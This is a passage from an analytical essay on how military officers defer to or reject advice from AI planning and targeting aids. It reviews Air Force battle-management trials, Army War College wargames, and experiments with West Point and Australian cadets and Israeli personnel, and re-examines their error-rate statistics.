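Two months later the best tool in DASH-3 reached 97%. Ohlund qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. His team had deliberately given the operators problems they weren't used to, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and an hour to work on them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered it. The 48% is a fair measure of how those people did on those problems, but not of how well the Air Force usually plans.

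The 97% is also the best of seven tools' scores, compared with a single figure for the humans. Henley gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans that the Air Force rated. These omissions matter because the highest of several scores tends to overstate the winner's true validity. If all seven tools had a true validity of 90% and the Air Force rated 30 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool would get 29 or 30 plans right by luck, for a score of 97% or better.

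Even if 97% of plans really are valid, a staff still has to catch the flawed ones. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten plans in a batch are sound is 0.97^10, or 74%, so 26% of batches contain at least one flawed plan. At 70% validity, 97% of batches do. But errors may well not be independent. If nobody has entered the cloud cover into the program, for example, all ten plans may depend on infrared weapons. In the extreme case, 97% of batches would be entirely sound and 3% entirely flawed. Flawed batches would then be rarer, but a staff that received one would have no sound plan to compare with the others.

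On the DASH-3 figures, a staff that took plans from the best tool without reading them would have ended up with a valid plan 97% of the time, twice as often as a staff that wrote its own. Relying heavily on a tool that accurate is not automation bias, so a high acceptance rate in Las Vegas would not have been cause for alarm. But officers may carry the habit of accepting plans to settings where the accuracy is lower, and whether they would notice the difference depends on how well they catch bad plans.

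The Air Force's releases on the three trials don't give that rate, and neither does the reporting by Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop and The War Zone. The trials measured speed, the number of options and the quality of the software's output. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output from a language model) in DASH-3, but this also describes the software. Henley writes that the organisers monitored the output themselves, so even a long list of hallucinations would not have shown whether the operators had spotted them.

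The releases contain only opinions about trust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical when she arrived at DASH-3 but came to see the tools as a time-saving starting point. She said that some outputs were about 80% of a solution and that this raised her trust. Her remark is more interesting than the usual testimonial because it suggests that she read the plans and found them incomplete. But it is still one officer's view in an official press release, and it doesn't show what she did with any particular plan.

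### Friendly conditions

The organisers of DASH-3 wanted the participants to be stressed, and hurried them. But the conditions were favourable to the software in at least four ways.

Operators and programs received the same briefing, with clean data that included spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The winning company had converted the briefing into a form its program could use. In war, someone would have to do the same with reports that arrive by the minute, and some of the reports would be wrong. Suppose that in one problem out of five, a critical fact is out of date and ruins any plan built on it. A tool whose plans are valid 97% of the time on good data would then produce valid plans only about 78% of the time. Its plans would look as polished as before, and every plan for an affected problem would share the flaw.

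The trials also ran on an unclassified network with approximations of real performance data. This was sensible, since certifying new software for the classified networks might take months. None of Henley's accounts of the 2025 trials mentions an enemy jamming the links. When a link fails in combat, a planning tool may keep producing plans from the last data it received, and the staff has to notice that the data is out of date.

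The accounts also do not mention deception. Unlike most software errors, a capable enemy's false reports are deliberately placed where they will do the most damage. For example, an enemy could park dummy launchers where a strike looks easy, so that the program ranks that strike first. A validity score from a trial without deception can't be used to estimate how often such deception would succeed, because the enemy will look for the cases in which it does.

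Finally, the engineers were present, as they had been at Yuma. A battle manager who found a recommendation strange could ask the person who wrote the code. Her trust at the end of the two weeks was in a program whose engineers were there to explain it, but in a command post at night she would have to use it without them.

It is unclear whether these trial conditions raise or lower deference to the tool. Reliable output and helpful engineers encourage people to relax. But a battle manager asked to criticise a prototype for its developer may be more alert to mistakes than she would be with an issued system that her commander expects her to use.

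The Air Force ran the trials to learn what to ask industry for. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test "expecting to pass", but his unit goes in expecting to discover something. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in DASH-3 was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could execute. The vendors had other aims. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, but one of them, Raft, announced a "99% success rate" in identifying and responding to hostile formations at a DASH event. Its founder called the event a critical opportunity to "showcase" the product, according to Defense and Munitions.

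### Larger trials in 2026

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week trial in May 2026 in which the Air Force linked three decisions. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third built courses of action (COAs) around them. The programs came from different companies. Developers sat directly behind the operators, whom the organisers had told to act as expert evaluators and look for weaknesses.

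Chaining programs compounds their errors. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time, independently, and nobody corrects any errors, the final plan is right 91% of the time. If each step is right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 34%. A person who checks the result after each step can stop an error from spreading, but each check slows the process. The organisers also gave all the programs a common screen layout, so that operators had the same experience whichever company's software was running. This makes the system easier to learn, but it could make it harder for an operator to notice that one company's program is repeatedly producing the errors.

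The published results again concern speed and opinion. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported more and better courses of action in the second week. By then the developers had improved the programs and the operators had a week's practice, so the improvement had at least two possible causes. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, for its article *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

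Another DASH followed in July. Its scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement, Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Vendors and operators could see measurements of their performance during each run, but her account contains no speeds or error rates. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war but harder to score. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College writes in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), "Faster is easy to measure; however, better is not." He points out that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation. If the Air Force keeps publishing speeds because they are what it can measure, the figures will become less and less useful for judging whether officers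 chose well.

The Army has its own, larger programme, Next Generation Command and Control, which combines data from many systems into one picture and uses AI to analyse it. That July it tested the system at Fort Irwin in California, where soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division fought an opposing force. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the trial was testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. The live opponent made this trial harder than the one on a simulator in Las Vegas, but the main measure in both was speed.

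An often-repeated claim about the efficiency of AI-enabled software is that 20 people using it in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Judging this claim would require knowing whether the two groups handled the same kinds of target to the same standard of proof, and whether the 20 included the people elsewhere who maintained the data and the software. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how often the 20 rejected a bad target. It does imply that each target received about a hundredth of the human labour. Much of the labour removed was probably clerical, but some of it may have been people looking at the same target a second time.

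### Staff colleges and wargames

Smaller trials in military schools come closer to measuring reliance on AI, though most record only opinions. In June 2025 the Swedish and Norwegian defence universities tested an AI decision aid during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise for master's students at a base in Norway. Three teams planned for the same scenario. One used the standard NATO method without AI, one used it with AI, and the third used AI with a different method based on systems thinking and design. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* lists the benefits as greater creativity, better support for decisions and less mental strain.

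Each method had only one team, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from the effect of the people. The universities set out to learn how AI affected the planning process and how participants perceived the tool, and the university's account gives no error rates. The one behaviour it describes is that the design team used the AI less, mainly because the tool's format did not suit the team's method. Someone who saw only a log of that team's activity might have mistaken the students' difficulty using the tool for algorithm aversion.

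The clearest case of deference to flawed advice comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, which was played by students on a course for theatre army staffs. One team had Donovan, a commercial system from Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors at first discouraged the team from using it. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan proposed a plan that looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play they realised that the plan would not work, but one player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

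Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the first recommendation anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game. Their account is valuable because it records how a team actually responded to bad advice. The team followed the advice, a commission error, and caught the mistake half an hour later, with at least one member dissenting. The episode doesn't show how much the machine contributed to the error, since no comparable team received the same plan from a human planner, and one team is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur. A newer model might have noticed the shortage of resources, but making such plans rarer would not show how the staff would respond to those that remained.

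Their second case is weaker. In a crisis exercise on 1 July, students on a course for Army strategists used Donovan while drafting American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They never mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan never prompted them to. This looks like an omission error, but the lead facilitator said students had been leaving Taiwan out since the subject faded from the news, so they might have missed it without the software. The same students ended with a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were evidently willing to depart from its advice. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential".

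The best-controlled of these trials, held in Germany, tested AI in intelligence analysis, which informs planning. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned serving soldiers on a master's programme to work with or without AI. After one exclusion, the AI group had 14 members and the control group 15. Both groups had 30 minutes and 50 news articles to assess the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The AI group could question a language model, read automatic summaries and see names and places highlighted, while the control group had a keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average, supplied the reference answers.

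The AI group scored over six and a half points higher on average, and its estimates of probability were closer to the experts'. The advantage was significant on questions with short factual answers but not on questions that called for an argument. The AI group was no more confident in its judgements than the control group, although it rated the software as very easy to use. Both groups had a 30-minute limit, so the experiment measured the quality of work in a fixed time, not speed. Comparing the AI group's 30 minutes with the hours the experts took therefore doesn't support Nitzl and colleagues' suggestion that AI can save time.

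The experiment also came very close to measuring deference. Two of the questions were tricks. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The researchers had in effect planted two errors, but they discuss them as a weakness of the software rather than a test of the people using it. The AI group outscored the control group on every item but one in that part of the experiment. If each trick question counted as an item, the AI group did better on at least one of them despite the faulty search, so some of its soldiers must have seen through the wrong answer or found the right one elsewhere. Counting how many of the 14 copied the AI's answer would have directly measured reliance on bad advice, though on a small scale.

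### Independent checks

Organisations with a stake in the outcome produced most of this evidence. The Air Force sponsored DASH, rated the plans and announced the results. The German study had a co-author who worked for Aleph Alpha, an AI company. These interests are no reason to suspect falsification, but a sponsor chooses which figures to release. For DASH-3, the Air Force released the best tool's score but not the worst tool's.

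The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is one of the US government bodies that could review such trials from outside the military. GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) found that the Army lacked detailed schedule and cost information for its new long-term command network, which increased the risk that some units would not receive it by 2032 as planned. GAO's recommendations address that gap. A complete budget and timetable would help Congress, but would not show whether a division's staff can recognise a bad recommendation from an AI tool. Meanwhile, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), the Army was preparing to extend parts of the system beyond the two divisions that had tried it for nearly a year, but acknowledged that other parts might go no further.

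That question is better suited to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether systems work in realistic use. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes the office's leading role in coordinating assessments of "kill chains" that involve more than one military service. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and an officer's decision to approve or reject a machine's recommendation is one of those steps.

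The Air Force may already hold much of the data needed to assess how often crews in DASH-2 chose a flawed plan. Henley reports that the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. If the wing recorded which options each crew saw and chose, and the Air Force kept its ratings of those options, an outside analyst could make the assessment without another trial.

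## Survey and screen experiments with cadets and soldiers

Counting how often people follow bad advice is much easier when each person works alone at a screen than when a whole staff is fighting a simulated battle. The researcher knows the right answer, chooses when the advice will be wrong, and can record every click. Researchers have run such experiments with officer cadets in the United States and Australia. A much larger Israeli study gave strike recommendations to 2,015 military personnel, but it compared how they responded to machines and to human analysts, so it doesn't show how often they would act on a bad recommendation from either.

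### Aircraft identification at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile, then received a teammate's opinion. The cadets had to check three features against a guide: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In the first five timed rounds, a careful cadet could see enough to work out the answer, but in the last five the image could hide one feature completely.

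The researchers assigned one of nine conditions at random. In eight of them, the cadet gave a first answer and then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm or analyst either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and the recommendation was either right or wrong. The cadet saw the first answer again and could keep or change it. In the ninth condition, the cadet learned that the team was out of contact and moved on without a chance to revise.

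This design has an advantage over the Air Force's trials in Las Vegas because the researchers could directly measure deference to flawed advice. They knew the right answer and gave wrong advice about as often as right advice. They also asked the cadets about their trust in AI.

The course director emailed all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course. Of these, 236 (44.6%) completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The participants were volunteers whose answers had no consequences for them, but they came from every field of study at the academy.

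For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an earlier survey from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. They included only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, though the reported figures for how often they did so differ. There were reasons to expect either group to do better. Officers may rely on software because they feel pressure to decide quickly, or because they know their own limits and overlook the software's. But West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they expect to use such systems in situations where a mistake could kill them.

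### Two sets of error rates

Kahn and colleagues first report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Later in the paper, they report 8.3% and 18.2% from a statistical model. Both sets of figures cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The two sets seem to differ because they use different denominators.

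| | West Point | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds, five per person | 1,180 | 3,510 |
| Rounds expected to have AI advice, right or wrong (four conditions in nine) | about 524 | about 1,560 |
| Trials behind the first set of rates | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of half of those trials | 7.8% | 18.0% |
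| Model of wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first set therefore appears to count every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. If about half of the advice was wrong, halving the denominator gives almost exactly the model's estimates. The model covers 870 trials, fewer than the 1,054 this would imply, but it would have had to exclude the many participants who have no trust score.

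The second set of figures is the one to use for *d*, the rate at which people follow wrong advice, which was about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. Quoting 3.9% as the chance that a cadet will accept a bad recommendation understates it by about half.

Even the better figure rests on only 20 decisions by cadets. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The simple test that Kahn and colleagues apply to the first set gives very strong evidence of a difference between the groups (*p* < 0.001), but it treats every trial as independent, although the same people contributed several. Their model allows for this, and its coefficient for West Point is about two and a half times its standard error, which corresponds to a *p*-value of roughly 0.01 and is still decent evidence of a difference.

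The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which they take as evidence against their prediction that cadets would show less aversion. But if the denominator again includes the wrong-advice trials, the cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of the roughly 258 trials where they received it, or nearly 90%. That seems implausibly high for cadets who were good at the task.

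The cadets almost certainly did not reject correct advice as often as the count suggests. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. If a cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the algorithm agree and kept that answer, the count apparently recorded a rejection of correct advice. The paper describes a filter that would keep only the cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is too large for the researchers to have applied it.

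A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they also got 77% of their first answers right in the easier rounds, and half the advice was right, the 516 trials would divide as follows.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | About 199, with nothing to correct | About 59: 29 switched, 30 did not |
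| **Wrong advice** | About 199: 20 switched, 179 did not | About 59, with the algorithm supporting the mistake |

On these assumptions, cadets who were right followed wrong advice about 10% of the time, and cadets who were wrong rejected right advice about half the time. The second estimate is shaky, because ten more or ten fewer right-advice trials would move it to roughly a third or two-thirds. The same calculation for the public, which got 52% of its practice rounds right, suggests that people who were wrong rejected right advice about 80% of the time. The nearly identical rates of 44% and 45% may therefore hide a large difference in the cadets' favour.

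In the lower-right cell, a cadet might call a friendly aircraft hostile, get the same answer from the algorithm, and leave the answer unchanged. The definition of switching counts this as a correct rejection of bad advice, though in combat it could end with the crew shooting down a friendly aircraft. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm an algorithm does by confirming a user's mistake.

The study also doesn't measure omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers, and every aircraft appeared on the screen with a request to classify it, so nobody could overlook one because an alert was missing. Without a second answer from those participants, the study also has no baseline for how often people change their minds anyway. A few of the 20 cadets' switches may have come from taking a second look and would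 have happened even without the algorithm.

### Why the cadets followed less bad advice

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public's practice score of 52% is about what people would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting a teammate's answer, especially if that teammate has been extensively tested. The participants had no way of knowing that the advice was right only about half the time, so it seems harsh to call their decision automation bias.

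The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, and the difference between the groups remains. But five practice rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill well. If every member of the public had had the same ability, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, close to the observed 0.25. Adjusting for the scores therefore removes only part of any effect of skill.

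The groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technical knowledge, that most people's understanding of AI had probably not changed much, and that the cadets' training was the main difference between the groups. The first argument is reasonable. The second is weaker, since they also accept that the cadets scored higher for AI background partly because of greater exposure to AI tools after 2022. The third is circular, because whether training was the main difference is the question in dispute.

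The model also does not adjust for country, although the cadets attended an American academy and the 702 members of the public came from nine countries. American students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison group. The result could reflect military training, but also three years of news about AI, greater skill at the task or something about American universities.

Knowledge of AI is the explanation with the most theory behind it. In the nine-country survey, people with the least AI background switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the young public,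 which puts the cadets above the level at which people switched most often.

But that curve counts all switches, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it describes reliance rather than automation bias. AI background had no significant effect in the later model of wrong-advice trials. That model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a hump-shaped one, but it does not directly support the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

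Trust scores were no better at predicting who would follow bad advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed bad advice more than twice as often. In the model, a person's attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed a wrong recommendation. A commander would have learned almost nothing from the questionnaire about which officers would catch bad advice. Some individual answers were more revealing. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

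The cadets were about as reluctant to switch after advice from a human analyst as after advice from AI. According to the paper's text, they switched 6.1% of the time after human advice and 6.5% after AI advice, a difference well within chance. The public's rates were 11.1% and 12.1%. Neither group seems to have deferred to the algorithm because it was an algorithm. The paper's summary statistics put overall switching much higher, at 14% and 23%, so the levels are less certain than the comparison. The experiment also included wrong advice from human analysts, so the researchers could have compared how often people followed it with the 8.3% and 18.2% for wrong AI advice, but the paper reports error rates only for AI advice.

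The description of the adviser did affect the cadets. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of justified confidence, since a well-trained officer should care whether a system has passed its tests. That concern is reasonable, but in this experiment a "tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as an untested one. An officer who receives a new planning tool with an assurance from its maker could likewise trust a claim that has no bearing on the tool's accuracy.

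### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether software that labels objects on the screen would change the decision to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched video clips as if through the sight of a remotely controlled gun, using a mouse to aim and fire.

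Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in the role of someone covering friendly soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In half the clips, a stranger came out of a cabin and approached one of the soldiers, carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. In the rest, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. The screen showed correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The rules of engagement required cadets to positively identify hostile intent before opening fire, so each clip had a presumed right answer.

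Dobos and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from correct labels or harm from incorrect ones, and concluded that the cadets had trusted their own eyes. The researchers note that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume that soldiers will take notice of it.

The researchers suggest that some cadets may have ignored the labels altogether, because they had been told that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading. Cadets also had less to defer to than at West Point. A label named an object, but the cadet still had to judge what the person meant to do. The briefing had warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a cadet could believe the label "rifle" and still hold fire.

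Dobos and colleagues write that the labels had "no real impact" on the cadets' decisions, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, which the researchers split among four models, one for each combination of clip type and resolution (higher or lower). Each model covered about 243 decisions on average, of which only about a third involved incorrect labels. In samples that small, a large effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

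The published coefficients and standard errors allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. The table converts them into the percentage of correct decisions on an average clip. The last column gives the range of results with wrong labels that is consistent with the data, assuming the result without labels stays fixed.

| Type of clip | Correct with no label | Correct with wrong label | Plausible range with wrong label |
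|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin, higher resolution | 73% | 67% | 50% to 80% |
| Cabin, lower resolution | 33% | 57% | 31% to 79% |
| Passer-by, higher resolution | 94% | 94% | 82% to 98% |
| Passer-by, lower resolution | 96% | 95% | 81% to 99% |

These ranges are approximate 95% intervals. They assume an ordinary logit model (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes) and labels spread evenly across the clips. The true ranges are probably wider if the original standard errors did not account for repeated decisions by the same cadet.

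For the higher-resolution cabin clips, the data are consistent with wrong labels lowering the share of correct decisions from 73% to 50%, or nearly one extra mistake in every four decisions about whether to shoot someone. They are also consistent with no effect or a small improvement. Cadets did better with wrong labels than with none when they saw the same clips at lower resolution, but this is probably noise. The experiment cannot rule out a dangerous effect.

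In the cabin clips, the cadets were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Converting the coefficients in the same way gives correct decisions about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera at higher resolution, and 82% and 14% at lower resolution. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so if the conversion is sound, the cadets usually shot the stranger when he held a camera.

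A correct label reading "camera" was exactly the help the cadets needed, but they made no detectable use of it. A fairly large benefit could again have gone undetected. At higher resolution, correct labels could have raised the share of correct decisions about the camera from roughly a third to nearly a half without producing a significant result. On the estimates as they stand, though, the cadets gained little by trusting their own eyes over the software, even if the result would reassure someone worried only about automation bias.

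The cadets might have relied on the labels more if they had been less sure of what they saw. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) designed a threat-identification task to leave people uncertain whether they were looking at combatants or civilians, and they describe the result as overtrust in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Much of a headquarters' work is closer to that task than to the cadets'. A commander approving a river crossing can't see the far bank or check every assumption behind the plan.

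### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes the largest of the military experiments. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in his blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

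Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a DSS. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

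The experiment is still substantial evidence against the common fear that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky complains that many legal and ethical scholars assume they will. Participants approved fewer strikes recommended by the system than by the human officers, when they should have approved more if they deferred to machines simply because they were machines. The sample is more than eight times the size of West Point's, the participants were military personnel, and the interface imitated a real one.

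Neither the abstract, Shereshevsky's account nor the project plan mentions advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, so it is unclear whether participants would have caught a bad recommendation. The plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a test of whether decision-makers would defer more to target intelligence from AI or from human analysts.

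Decisions about collateral damage often have no clear right answer against which to judge participants' choices. A strike that would kill many civilians may be lawful if the target is important enough, and experienced officers can disagree about where the line falls. Refusing such a strike may therefore be a mistake or prevent one. Participants approved the same kind of strike less often when a machine recommended it than when a human officer did, which is one form of algorithm aversion. This result alone doesn't show that the extra refusals were errors. Participants may have judged the machine's recommendations about right and trusted the human officers too readily.

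### Preferring a human source and catching errors

People can generally prefer human sources and still be poor at detecting machine errors. In the invented example below, 90% of the recommended strikes are sound and 10% are flawed, whether they come from a human or a machine.

| Source | Sound strikes approved | Flawed strikes approved | All strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 80% | 30% | 75% |
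| AI system | 60% | 50% | 59% |

Officers approve far fewer of the machine's strikes than of the analyst's, so the last column correctly indicates algorithm aversion. But they also approve half of the machine's flawed strikes, compared with 30% of the analyst's, which that column alone doesn't show. This could happen if officers know from experience how analysts go wrong but are unfamiliar with the unusual mistakes that software makes. They would then distrust the machine in general without being able to tell when it was wrong.

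By the earlier formula, a difference in overall approval combines a difference in *a*, the approval of sound advice, with a difference in *d*. When most advice is sound, *a* has more influence on the result, so overall approval can be much higher for one source even when the quantity that matters most for safety differs in the opposite direction.

The same problem affects the encouraging result about explanations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the reasons behind a recommendation, reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Suppose that, in the example, these features raise approval of the AI system's sound strikes from 60% to 77%, and of its flawed strikes from 50% to 57%. Overall approval would then be 75%, the same as for the analyst, but officers would be approving more flawed strikes than before.

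Explanations might instead help officers reject the flawed strikes, which would be a real improvement and may be what the Israeli researchers observed. But a closed gap is consistent with either outcome, and there is some reason to worry about the worse one. Kahn and colleagues, citing a review of automation bias, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

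Approval rates also don't show how many strikes officers approve. In a separate theoretical argument, Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At the rates in the table, officers would approve 75 of the human targets in a year and about 30 of the AI targets every day. They would approve far more strikes from the AI system despite being more sceptical of each recommendation. If one in ten AI targets were flawed and officers approved half of those, they would approve two or three bad strikes a day. Reports from Gaza have raised concerns about this kind of mass production of targets, which an experiment on single decisions can't test.

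### Senior officers' stated trust

Cadets and junior soldiers seldom command anything larger than a platoon. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran the study whose participants were closest to senior command. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American services draw many of their generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Most respondents were between 36 and 55.

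Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to learn which product features people value. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and the rules governing its use. After each description, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one added to trust.

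Officers put more trust in more precise technology, with average trust of 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. They also trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, when people kept some control over it, and when international rules governed it. When Lushenko repeated a description before and after the nine tasks, officers gave the same answer 87% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

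He argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that the officers' attitudes depend on what a system is like. But an officer can hold discriminating views about AI in general and still accept a bad plan when tired. The survey gave officers no recommendations, so it did not test whether they would defer to one. At West Point, where researchers measured both attitudes and behaviour, attitudes did not predict who would follow bad advice.

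The survey's wording is another difficulty. Before rating the technology, officers learned how many civilians had died, how many friendly soldiers it had saved and how much it had contributed to the mission, so they were judging it by its results. A commander has to decide whether to act on a recommendation before there are any results, and may have only the system's own forecast of them.

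## Short simulator sessions and rare failures

Someone answering a survey can give each question their full attention. A pilot in a simulator has to keep flying while software gives advice, a slow decision leaves less time for the next one, and an early mistake may still be causing trouble minutes later. One would expect people to stop checking the software under these conditions, and researchers can create them in a simulator while still planting errors in the advice and logging every action.

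Simulator sessions are seldom long enough, though. They usually last an hour or two, whereas a staff at war may use the same tool for months. If the tool is reliable, most people in a short session will never see it fail unless the researchers make it fail far more often than it would in service.

### Competing tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the standard account of why people miss machine errors. People become complacent, meaning they watch an automated system less closely than they should, when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This happens to both beginners and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it. If this account is right, a test that gives officers only one task will tend to make them look more careful than they are.

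In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from several fields and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically where people had to diagnose a problem and checking the advice was complicated. They link the bias to mental load in general, not just to multitasking. Comparing a ten-page plan with the map, for example, is a single task that places a heavy mental load on a staff officer. They also found that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, so the older evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

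*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the best-known early simulator studies, in which pilots in airline-style cockpits flew scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. After a false engine-fire alert, pilots shut down the engine, and when describing their decisions later, they tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. An interviewer with no record of the instruments would have concluded that the decision was well supported. Military exercises that rely on debriefings have the same weakness.

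Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied imperfect advice in a simulated command-and-control task, which was closer to a headquarters' work. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) used the same task in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, with 100 people aged 18 to 28. The screen showed a map with three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six artillery units and a headquarters. Participants had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should engage it. An aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances needed to check it.

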